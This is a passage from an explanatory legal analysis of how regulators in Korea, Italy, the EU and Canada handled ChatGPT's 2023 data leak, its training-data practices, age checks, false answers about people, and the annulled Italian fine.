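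The same amendment raised the maximum penalty for the worst leaks to 10% of revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation. This maximum applies, for example, when a company exposes the data of more than ten million people through gross negligence. Late notice can increase a penalty by up to 30% if the company also took no steps to contain the damage, such as warning people. The increase would have mattered little to OpenAI in 2023, because the commission found no security violation and so had no large penalty to increase. The commission has promised a period of guidance until the end of 2027.

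### How soon is a report worth having?

Breach notification is supposed to let people protect themselves, and the PIPC gives this reason when it urges companies to meet the deadline. Someone who knows that a stranger may have her name, email address and last four card digits can be suspicious of an email that quotes those digits and asks her to "confirm" the rest. The warning is most useful before such an email arrives. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, gives the same reason for Korea's new rule on suspected leaks, which lets people limit the harm while the company is still finding out what happened.

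An early report lets an authority check whether the company has stopped the leak and whether it is telling the right people in a language they read. The PIPC could do little of this in the first weeks because it did not yet know whether the leak involved any Koreans.

The argument against short deadlines is that companies know very little on the first day. The engineers who could work out what happened are also busy stopping it, and a lawyer who has to file by the next day will file something vague. In OpenAI's case, a report sent on Tuesday would have described chat titles and might well have missed the payment data, the part the commission later counted. Short deadlines also encourage companies to report trivial incidents to be safe, and authorities then have to sort through them. The European Commission accepted some of this reasoning in November 2025, when it proposed extending the GDPR's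 deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches that put people at high risk.

Korea, like the GDPR, deals with the problem by allowing reports in stages. A company may also delay telling the people affected while it takes urgent steps to stop the leak from spreading. Staged reports solve most of the problem for authorities, who can read a short first report and wait for a better one. They work less well for the public, because people who receive three emails about the same leak, each correcting the last, may stop reading them.

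A company that reports a leak in stages can also miss the deadline at a later stage. The retailer GS Retail reported a leak to the Korean authorities and then discovered that it involved another 1,599 people. The commission fined it 3 million won in August 2026 for not reporting them within 72 hours. GS Retail also had to pay 12.8 billion won for the weak security behind its leaks.

The argument for longer deadlines is only a limited defense of OpenAI. Even a 72-hour deadline, counted from Monday morning, would have expired on Thursday, a day before OpenAI published its full account. The company could have told the authorities about the leak of chat titles, which it knew about from the start, and added the leak of payment data later.

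### What counts as a leak

Later exposures of chatbot data were often less clear-cut. The simplest was in January 2025, when researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Leaving a database unprotected is a security failure, so the GDPR's reporting duty very probably applied, at least if the logs included Europeans' chats.

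In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health and other private matters. The users had created a link to share the chat and then ticked a box that made it "discoverable". Many probably hadn't understood what the box did, and OpenAI removed the option within days. OpenAI probably had no duty to notify anyone, since the system had done what the users told it to do, even though a chat might include the diagnosis of a friend like Anna Keller, who hadn't chosen to publish it.

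xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a weaker defence. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with its chatbot Grok. Users had pressed a share button, but xAI had not warned them that this would put the chat on a page that search engines could find. They had agreed to show it to whoever received the link, which is not the same as publishing it. SK Telecom's case is the nearest Korean comparison, because there too the data was on a page that search engines could reach. But nobody had meant to share the administrator page with anyone, whereas Grok's pages existed to be shared. Whether xAI had to notify people depends on whether a badly designed feature counts as a failure of security. There is a good argument that it does when the design puts private conversations in front of the whole internet.

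A chatbot's false answer about a person, such as an invented murder conviction, does not trigger Article 33 of the GDPR, and probably does not trigger Korea's reporting duty either. Since September 2026 the Korean duty has also covered the forgery, alteration or damage of personal data, but the new wording is meant for attacks such as ransomware, in which someone tampers with data that a company holds. An invented answer leaves the stored data unchanged. The separate incident rules in newer AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, cover some harms from false answers.

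It is harder to say what should happen when a model repeats a true fact from its training data, such as Anna's diagnosis. Her personal data has reached a stranger, as in an ordinary leak, but nobody broke in and the software worked normally. Even if an authority decided that this was a breach, the provider might never learn of it, because someone who reads about Anna's illness in a chatbot's answer may not know that the information is private, or even that it is true. In March 2023, by contrast, users could see at once that the chat titles were not theirs, and they complained.

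## Italy's order against ChatGPT, its fine and the ruling that annulled it

The leak also led Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, to investigate OpenAI. Much like Korea's commission, the Garante learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March 2023, ten days after the leak, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for four weeks.

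### The emergency order

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, using a power reserved for cases too urgent to wait for the board. The board ratified it on 8 April. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* sets two English machine translations of the order, Decision 112, side by side. It has four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
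- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, so the data was inaccurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, and younger children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development.

The leak had drawn the Garante's attention, but it is not on the list. Stanzione objected to how ChatGPT normally worked, so fixing the bug would not have been enough.

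The order was a temporary limitation on processing. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, disobeying it was a crime, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain itself. According to the legal news service IRIS Merlin, OpenAI chose to block users in Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate. Stanzione had not ordered it to take the website offline. The block stopped new chats from Italy, but it did not help Italians whose names were in the training text, and a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about someone in Milan. Read literally, the order also covered that processing, but the Garante does not seem to have insisted on it.

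### Nine conditions for coming back

OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and then sent two letters. On 11 April the board set nine conditions in Decision 114. It would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The conditions in the table come from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and OpenAI's responses come from the authority's later decision on the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

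| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data and what rights they have | 30 April 2023 | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put an objection and deletion form online for Europeans |
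| 3. Give them a tool to correct false data about them in answers, or to have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or through the same form, and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register, and show it to existing users when they return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
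| 5. Stop citing the contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interests | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interests, give users an easy way to object to training on their chats | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask every user's age and exclude minors | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13; let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they confirmed a parent's consent |
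| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, then carry it out | 31 May and 30 September | Proposed several methods in May and hired the company Yoti in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. Two of its responses did not fully meet the conditions as worded. The age gate was supposed to exclude minors, but a 14-year-old could pass it by confirming that a parent agreed. There was also still no tool that reliably corrected false statements about a person, for the same technical reasons that make Anna Keller's case hard.

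OpenAI later told the Garante that it handled correction requests by training the model further where it could, and otherwise by filtering the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. For deletion requests, it said it blocked the data from the answers and left it out of the training of future models. If Anna asked for deletion, ChatGPT would stop repeating her diagnosis, but the existing model would not change. OpenAI argued that data should count as "dematerialised" once it has been split into tokens, the fragments of words on which a model trains.

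To meet the eighth condition, OpenAI ran a short trial and then settled on three ways for Italian users to prove their age. They could scan an identity document, authorise a tiny payment on a credit card, or take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimated their age. Yoti passed on only the result and a session number. OpenAI put the selfie method's average error at 1.79 years, which is too large to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

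OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over the media campaign. On 15 May the newspaper La Repubblica published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought space in that paper and in La Stampa. OpenAI also proposed making a video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante considered these below expectations. The Garante also refused to lend its logo. This dispute later accounted for more than a third of the fine.

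### What four weeks without ChatGPT did to developers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. To estimate the effect of the Italian block, they compared the change in Italian users' output after it with the change elsewhere, assuming that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered.

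The study also examined how people got around the block, comparing Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures resembled Italy's. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides where a user is, indicated a significant rise in the use of circumvention tools. This probably explains part of the quick recovery. Because some of the Italians in the study were soon using ChatGPT again, it measured the effect of a disruption rather than a complete loss of access. Anyone who made their connection appear to come from another country was also not covered by protections designed for people connecting from Italy.

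A later paper gives a second reason for caution about the 50% figure. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured quality as well as quantity. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced developers in Italy briefly produced more code, and better code, perhaps because they had been spending time on suggestions they could not judge. Experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. This larger study does not support the idea that the block halved the output of Italian programmers for any length of time.

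### The decision to fine OpenAI

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It had left out sites with large volumes of personal data but said it could not exclude all personal information, because the model needs some to learn how language works and to answer questions. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, heard OpenAI in April, and found five violations in Decision 755, adopted on 2 November.

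OpenAI had reported the leak on 23 March 2023, within 72 hours, but only to the Irish data-protection authority. It was founding a subsidiary in Dublin the next day and assumed that the Irish authority would inform its counterparts. Because OpenAI did not yet have an EU base, it should have reported the leak to the authority of every member state with affected users, including Italy, which had 440. The Garante considered this violation minor because the leak was small and OpenAI had fixed it quickly and had notified one authority.

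**The legal basis for training.** The GDPR requires a company to choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data, and to be able to prove that it did. OpenAI and its lawyers began documenting the choice on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had been a "research preview" and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered and used it. The Garante rejected this because OpenAI had itself offered the service by putting a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify the training. It considered that a continuing question and sent it to Ireland's data protection authority.

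**Transparency.** In March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy was in English only, and the link to it appeared too late in registration for people to read the policy before entering their data. The policy said that OpenAI might use users' data to "improve" its services, which few would have understood to mean training a language model, and it contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and notices it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them, least of all people who had never used ChatGPT. The objection is hard to answer, especially since OpenAI also said the chatbot's popularity had surprised it.

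OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI had no way to check users' ages or whether they had permission. It said that Italian law and the GDPR do not require age verification. The Garante answered that OpenAI relied on a contract with its users as the legal basis for providing the service, so it had to be able to show that the contract was valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

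OpenAI had disobeyed the ninth condition, which concerned a media campaign, by acting without the Garante's agreement and choosing a campaign too small and too short to reach the public.

The Garante calculated the fine in three parts: €9 million for the violations concerning legal basis, transparency and children, €5.68 million for the inadequate campaign of newspaper advertisements, and €320,000 for the unreported leak. The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign, whose content it would again have to approve.

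Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate, since the penalty for Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance, was not much higher, at €20 million. But it found the violations hard to dispute. The finding on the campaign looks the most open to criticism, since OpenAI had fallen short of the order more than it had ignored it. The finding on non-users is stronger, because they could include practically everyone in Italy with any information about them on the web, and none of them had been told.

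The Garante did not fine OpenAI for ChatGPT's false answers, which were one of the four grounds for the emergency order. It agreed with OpenAI that the company's work on accuracy was still developing, classed the possible violation as continuing, and sent this part of the case to Ireland too.

### The ruling in Rome

Ireland is involved in the case because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Each national authority normally enforces the GDPR on its own territory, but if a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads in cross-border cases. The other authorities cooperate with it and can comment on and object to its draft decisions. The rule spares companies two dozen parallel investigations and puts most large American technology companies under the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission.

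OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but registering a company does not by itself create an establishment, which has to be a real and lasting operation. On 15 February 2024 the subsidiary took over the service for European users, and the Irish authority formally confirmed its status. That was 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings and more than eight months before it imposed the fine.

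OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Damiana Colla, sitting as a single judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the entire decision. Her reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. She accepted the first ground, that the Garante was no longer competent, and did not examine the other nine. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the €15 million fine was too high.

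The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. In a 2019 opinion, the EDPB wrote that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations. It said that OpenAI's violations, such as the failure to report the leak on 23 March 2023 and the lack of a documented legal basis on the day of the launch, were complete before February 2024. It concluded that only the authority competent at that time could punish them.

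The argument depended heavily on one paragraph of the 2019 opinion, in which the EDPB described the questions before it as concerning "mainly" continuing violations. Colla disagreed, since "mainly" does not mean "only". She thought the EDPB mentioned continuing violations because a company is more likely to move while one is under way. She added that, in practice, a court would have to examine the merits, including whether a violation had ended, before it knew whether the authority had any power to act. One company could also end up facing several authorities over the same launch, as OpenAI did here.

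Finally, the Garante argued that an authority must apply the law in force when the violation took place. Colla answered that the law had not changed but OpenAI's situation had, and that the EDPB's opinion provided for such a change. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

The Garante's distinction had some basis. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT had also written, in a footnote, that cases about violations of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority. But the Garante applied the distinction inconsistently, which supports Colla's worry. When it justified its competence, it treated the violations on legal basis, transparency and children as complete on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. When it calculated the fine, it described the same violations as lasting until 30 March 2023.

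Christakis and Monga criticise the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They think that who can act should depend on whether a violation has ended or is continuing. The Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, and they doubt that it can punish conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If it can't, no authority could punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. They give the example of the Chinese provider DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no base in the EU. If DeepSeek opened one a month before the first fine, every pending case would collapse, and perhaps no authority could take them up.

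The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026), in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, writes that the Irish authority will presumably take over the violations. This is the more natural reading of the 2019 opinion, because the EDPB wrote that the case continues before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority had to drop it. But the opinion is not binding, and Christakis and Monga are right that the EU's Court of Justice has yet to settle the question. Until it does, a company under investigation has a good reason to quickly open an office in the country whose authority it prefers.

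The ruling did not affect the emergency order of 2023. Colla also noted that a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures when another country's authority is leading the case, so another Italian block remains possible. The Garante could challenge the judgment only before the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. In March 2026 the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and no appeal appears to have become public since. The Irish authority does not appear to have announced any decision about ChatGPT's launch either.

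### What the European regulators settled on paper

While the cases stalled, the authorities agreed on guidance. The EDPB had set up its ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante published its conditions. The taskforce reported in May 2024, but its views were preliminary because the national investigations were still open.

The taskforce divided the work of a chatbot into stages, from collecting and filtering the training text to training on users' chats, so that authorities could examine the legal basis of each one separately. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests both for scraping and for training on what users typed or uploaded. For scraping, according to the law firm Ashurst's summary, *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, the balancing of interests depends partly on the provider's safeguards. Those the taskforce suggested included collecting data by precise criteria, leaving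 out sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The taskforce also said that providers cannot use their terms of service to make users responsible for the personal data in a chat, since anyone who opens a chatbot to the public has to expect people to type such data into it.

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested during its dispute with Meta. It deals first with whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued that summer that language models store none. If this were right, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself, and Anna Keller could demand nothing about its parameters. The EDPB refused to adopt a general rule either way. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone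 could extract a person's data directly from the model and that someone would obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover every method the provider or an outsider is reasonably likely to use.

Under this test, Anna has a strong case if a stranger can obtain her diagnosis by typing her name. Her case is weak if the provider filtered names out of the training text, used a training method that limits memorisation, and tested the finished model against known attacks without recovering anything. The provider has to document these steps, and an authority may conclude that the model is not anonymous if the documents do not show them.

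The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interests can justify training, and listed measures that may tip the balance in the provider's favour. A provider can replace names with codes, leave some time between collecting data and using it, let people object before training begins without giving a reason, and respect the files that site owners use to exclude scrapers. It gets credit only for measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so deleting data that it was obliged to delete does not count.

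The opinion also covers training that was unlawful, for instance because the provider had no legal basis. Three situations can follow.

If the developer also runs the model and personal data remains in it, the authority must judge case by case how far the original violation affects the later use. If another company runs it, that company must have suitably checked how the developer trained the model, and it could hardly overlook an earlier ruling against the developer. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the original violation does not make later use unlawful.

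Under the last rule, a developer could break the law and keep the product, but the EDPB says authorities can still punish the training. They may fine the developer, limit its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data. If lesser measures would not be enough, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model.

Opinion 28/2024 specifies which facts an authority has to establish, but not what the result would be for ChatGPT. It also does not cover sensitive data, although information about health and political opinions appears throughout any large scrape of the web. The taskforce had briefly addressed such data, saying that checking every item in a scrape is hardly possible, so filters at collection and again before training matter most.

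### Did enforcement fail?

Authorities in several countries opened investigations in 2023, but the only final decision on ChatGPT's launch has been annulled, which leaves very little precedent. Cross-Border Data Forum also reports that, in the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon over advertising because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. However, the Luxembourg court largely upheld the findings of violations. The Rome judgment contains nothing comparable, so providers cannot learn from it whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful.

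Products did change, though, and Cross-Border Data Forum gives the authorities much of the credit. The best evidence is the record of the Italian case, which shows what OpenAI was already doing and what it did only after the order. OpenAI had put an opt-out form for users online in February 2023 and revised its privacy policy on 14 March, before the Garante acted. But at its hearing, OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. The Garante also found no sign that OpenAI had planned age checks before then. Without the intervention, OpenAI probably would not have introduced age checks or an opt-out for non-users so soon.

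In spring 2024 Meta announced that it would train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The Irish authority objected before any training on those posts had begun, and in June Meta agreed to pause the plan. It resumed in May 2025, with clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's answers. That month the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop the training, and accepted at least provisionally that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The pause delayed Meta by almost a year, but the company did not have to ask its users for consent, which was the main demand of the campaigners who had complained.

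X, Elon Musk's social network, had already started training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop it. No lead authority had used this power against an AI company before. X undertook to suspend the processing and made the undertaking permanent in September, which ended the case. The undertaking covered posts X had processed between May and August 2024 and did not settle whether such training is lawful. The Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

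These cases give little support to the idea that friendly pressure is enough. OpenAI changed ChatGPT under a binding order, while the Italian market was closed to it, and X gave in after the authority had gone to court. Only Meta paused by agreement, and it knew that the Irish authority could do more. In all three cases the authorities acted quickly, either before or during training or while OpenAI badly wanted to get back online. The fine came 18 months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, so it could not have had the same effect even if the court had upheld it.

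The method also has limits. A provider can write a notice, add a form or ask for a date of birth within a few weeks. Correcting what a model has learned about a person is much harder, and on that point OpenAI offered the Garante an email address and a promise of further research. An arrangement between an authority and one company does not help someone like Lukasz Olejnik, the researcher who complained in Poland about ChatGPT's biography of him, because it gives him no ruling to cite. The Garante sent its file on ChatGPT's false answers to the Irish authority in November 2024, and that authority has apparently published no findings on it.

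## Canada's three-year investigation of ChatGPT

Canada's privacy regulators reached findings on ChatGPT's false answers and on most of the other questions that the European cases left open. Canada has a federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), and Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own laws. In April 2023 the federal Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation after one person complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. In May he closed that investigation and began a wider one with the regulators of those three provinces.

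The four published their conclusions on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They agreed that OpenAI had broken all four laws when it built and launched ChatGPT, but disagreed about whether it had since corrected the violations.

### What the regulators could and could not examine

The inquiry covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. It excluded later models, image and video tools, and products that OpenAI's business customers built with its technology. The regulators received long written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers and interviewed employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they tested ChatGPT in the federal commissioner's laboratory, where staff opened accounts, exported their data and asked the chatbot about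 people.

OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators could see what a user sees, but they relied on OpenAI's descriptions and test results for the training data and the filters. This matters most for the remedies, which depend largely on a filter that no regulator has inspected.

OpenAI also disputed that Canadian law applied to anything it did before 30 November 2022, since it had no office, staff or product in Canada until then. It had tried a similar argument in Italy. The regulators answered that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from Canadians' data, that this work could not be separated from its later sale of the service, and that the company still held the datasets and trained on them. OpenAI also argued that the laws exempt answers people generate for personal or domestic use. The regulators replied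 that the exemption protects individuals, and that a company with several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada is not acting for domestic purposes.

### Appropriate purpose, and the filter that came later

The test in Canadian law is whether a reasonable person would consider a company's use of personal information appropriate. The regulators looked at how sensitive the data was, whether OpenAI had a legitimate need, whether the method worked, whether a less intrusive one would have worked as well at a similar cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy.

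The investigators accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose. They also accepted the use of customers' chats, because OpenAI had trained on only a small part of them, detached them from accounts and removed some identifiers. They objected to the scale of the scraping. OpenAI's training text contained trillions of words. The company had removed pirated material, adult sites, hate speech and duplicates, and for GPT-4 also sites that compile people's personal details. It had not removed social media or websites aimed at children, and the data probably included discussion forums.

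OpenAI called the personal information in this text incidental. It said that models need informal conversation to learn how people talk, and that fully anonymising the text would ruin the models. It pointed to a Google experiment with differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can retain about any one person. The resulting model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

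The regulators answered that OpenAI had since found a less intrusive method itself. In reply to their preliminary findings, the company described a new tool that detects and masks identifying details in scraped pages, licensed data and users' chats before training. The tool uses context to distinguish private people from public figures and fictional characters. It is supposed to mask a politician's home address but keep an office address.

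If a forum post reads "Anna Keller has multiple sclerosis", the tool should detect that the name belongs to a private person and mask it. The model then learns from a sentence about somebody with multiple sclerosis, which is harmless. But if the post also mentions her village and her job, her neighbours may still recognise her with her name masked.

OpenAI tested the tool on a public collection of about 300,000 artificial text samples. After extra training on a small part of the collection, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information, with a false-positive rate of 3–6%. In a second test, on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts labelled by professional annotators, its results largely matched theirs. It detected 25% more identifiers than the outside filter OpenAI had used before, with over 96% fewer false positives.

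These results are good, but the tests used artificial text, and the first test's text was much like what the tool was trained on. Real web pages are messier. Even a tool that caught 98% of identifiers would miss 20 million in a scrape that contained a billion.

I doubt that the tool proves as much about the past as the regulators thought. They concluded that, "with innovation and forethought", OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less intrusively at a comparable cost. A filter that works in 2025 does not show that one was affordable in 2022, when the language models that make such filters effective were only just becoming available. But leaving out social media and children's sites needed no new technology, and the regulators' finding would have been stronger if they had based it on that.

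### Consent to training

Under PIPEDA, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. Otherwise it may rely on implied consent, which it infers from the circumstances. OpenAI relied on implied consent for scraped pages. It said that training brings large public benefits, that it cannot notify people it cannot identify, and that anyone who posts on the open web expects less privacy. For the last point it cited a 2025 Alberta judgment about the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, in which the court held that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

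The regulators thought the comparison with search engines did not hold in 2022. People had known about search engines for decades, but hardly anyone had heard of a chatbot that writes new text about people, some of it invented. Some of the scraped posts were many years old, and many were written about people who did not know the posts existed. Nobody could object in time either, because website owners could not block OpenAI's own scraper until August 2023, after OpenAI had gathered most of the text for both models.

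For users' own chats, OpenAI relied on a notice that conversations might be reviewed and used for training. Account holders saw the notice once, and people without an account saw it only after entering their first prompt and getting an answer. By then, they might already have shared sensitive information, such as a friend's diagnosis. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent.

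The regulators were also unimpressed that, by OpenAI's account, only a negligible number of Canadians had opted out of training by October 2023. Until April 2024, users who switched off training in the settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a "deceptive design pattern". Users who found an online form could opt out and keep their history. Some people using a phone browser without an account had no setting to switch off training until 4 November 2025.

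### Openness and accuracy

OpenAI described its training data in one sentence of a help article, as public information from the internet, licensed information, and information from users and human trainers. Someone who had posted on a health forum would not necessarily realize that this included her posts. The privacy policy did not mention training before June 2023 and had no French version until May 2024. OpenAI replied that its wording matched what competitors publish and that more detail would burden it for little benefit. The regulators wanted the main categories of sources described in language people could understand, but did not ask for a list of every source.

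In OpenAI's own accuracy tests, GPT-4 scored 70–80% across nine subjects, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators inferred that between 20% and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not measure the system as a whole, or answers about people. This is a fair objection, but OpenAI had no accuracy figures for answers about people when the regulators asked for them. It offered an outside study with an error rate of 3%, but that study tested only how faithfully chatbots summarise a document they are given.

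PIPEDA requires information to be only as accurate as its purpose demands, so an assessment of a housing application must be more accurate than a wedding speech. Users therefore need some idea of how often the chatbot is wrong, and a way to check its answers. In the laboratory, the regulators found a small grey disclaimer at the bottom of the page. GPT-3.5 never cited sources, and GPT-4 did so only when it searched the web. In one test, the chatbot wrongly said that an academic had taken part in a research project, and repeated the claim when the tester asked again.

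Newer models have improved, though the published figures are hard to compare:

| Test | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Questions about people, designed to provoke false answers; no web search | 15.5% to 70% accurate depending on the model, 41% on average |
| LongFact, questions about people or things | Detailed factual questions, put to GPT-5 Thinking | 0.8% hallucination rate with web search, 1.4% without |
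| FActScore | Biographies of notable people, by GPT-5 Thinking | 1.0% with web search, 3.7% without |

The last two results concern people who are widely covered on the web. They offer little reassurance about private people, such as the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, because a model has few pages about them to learn from or look up. Web search also has a drawback for privacy. When the regulators put the same questions to both models, GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it.

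The federal commissioner accepted web search, the published tests and better warnings as a sufficient remedy. Quebec made no finding on accuracy, because its law requires accurate data only when a company uses the data to make a decision about someone. British Columbia's duty is also narrower, and its regulator found a violation only where someone had used an answer to make such a decision or the information had gone to another organisation.

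### Access, correction and deletion

A user who asked for her data received a link that expired after 24 hours. It led to files, with names such as "model_comparisons.json", that even the regulators could not fully understand. The files did not show which other companies had received her data, and the accompanying email did not include instructions for challenging an incomplete reply.

People who wanted to know what the training data contained about them got less information. OpenAI searches the data only for details that point to one person, in practice an email address or a telephone number. If someone provides only a name, OpenAI will say whether it appears in the data but won't disclose the surrounding text, which might concern another person with the same name. It says that each search requires custom engineering because the data has no index. The regulators acknowledged the difficulty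 but thought OpenAI had to do more because it had collected so much data without strong safeguards.

OpenAI handles false answers about people with the two methods it described to the Italian authority. It trains the model further and, if that fails, blocks the answers. It can block a person's name, so that ChatGPT stops answering questions about them. It can now also steer the model to search the web before answering questions about someone who has complained. For a public figure, OpenAI can block one false detail and leave the rest.

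Canadian privacy laws give people no general right to have their data deleted, but people may withdraw consent, and a company must not keep data it no longer has grounds to hold. OpenAI handles deletion requests as it does in Italy, without changing the existing model. It may refuse if it considers the person a public figure, which generally means having a Wikipedia page.

All of these routes work only if OpenAI can match the data to the person, and it gave the regulators no figures on how often it can. The federal commissioner still accepted the new arrangements, partly because the filter should leave less data to correct or delete. He added that data OpenAI cannot link to anyone may not be personal information. That reasoning is a problem for someone with a common name, because her neighbours may recognise her in an answer even if OpenAI's engineers cannot.

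### Retention and accountability

OpenAI deletes the chats of a closed account within 30 days, with a few exceptions, and keeps the chats it has selected for training for up to three years. It had no time limit for the raw data it scraped from the web, which it meant to keep for as long as it went on training new models, so that researchers could repeat and audit earlier work. The raw data includes pages that their owners have since corrected or taken down, as well as material that OpenAI filters out before training. A breach could therefore expose more data than the models were trained on.

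OpenAI has since adopted a formal retention policy that moves datasets no longer needed for training into a restricted archive, where they are kept as a scientific record. The federal commissioner accepted this for future datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully. Quebec did not, because its law requires a company to destroy or anonymise data once it has served its purpose, and OpenAI had not told users about the archive.

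On accountability, the regulators found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without measuring how accurate it was about people and without a retention policy for personal information. They quoted an OpenAI co-founder, who told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the model "likes to fabricate things" but that the company went ahead because limited tests showed it to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models. OpenAI did not deny the remark but argued that the regulators should not rely on it. The remark is still strong evidence that the company knew of the problem before the launch and judged ChatGPT against its competitors rather than against its legal obligations.

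### One set of facts, four laws

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* attributes the different outcomes to differences between the laws. The most important difference concerns consent for scraped data.

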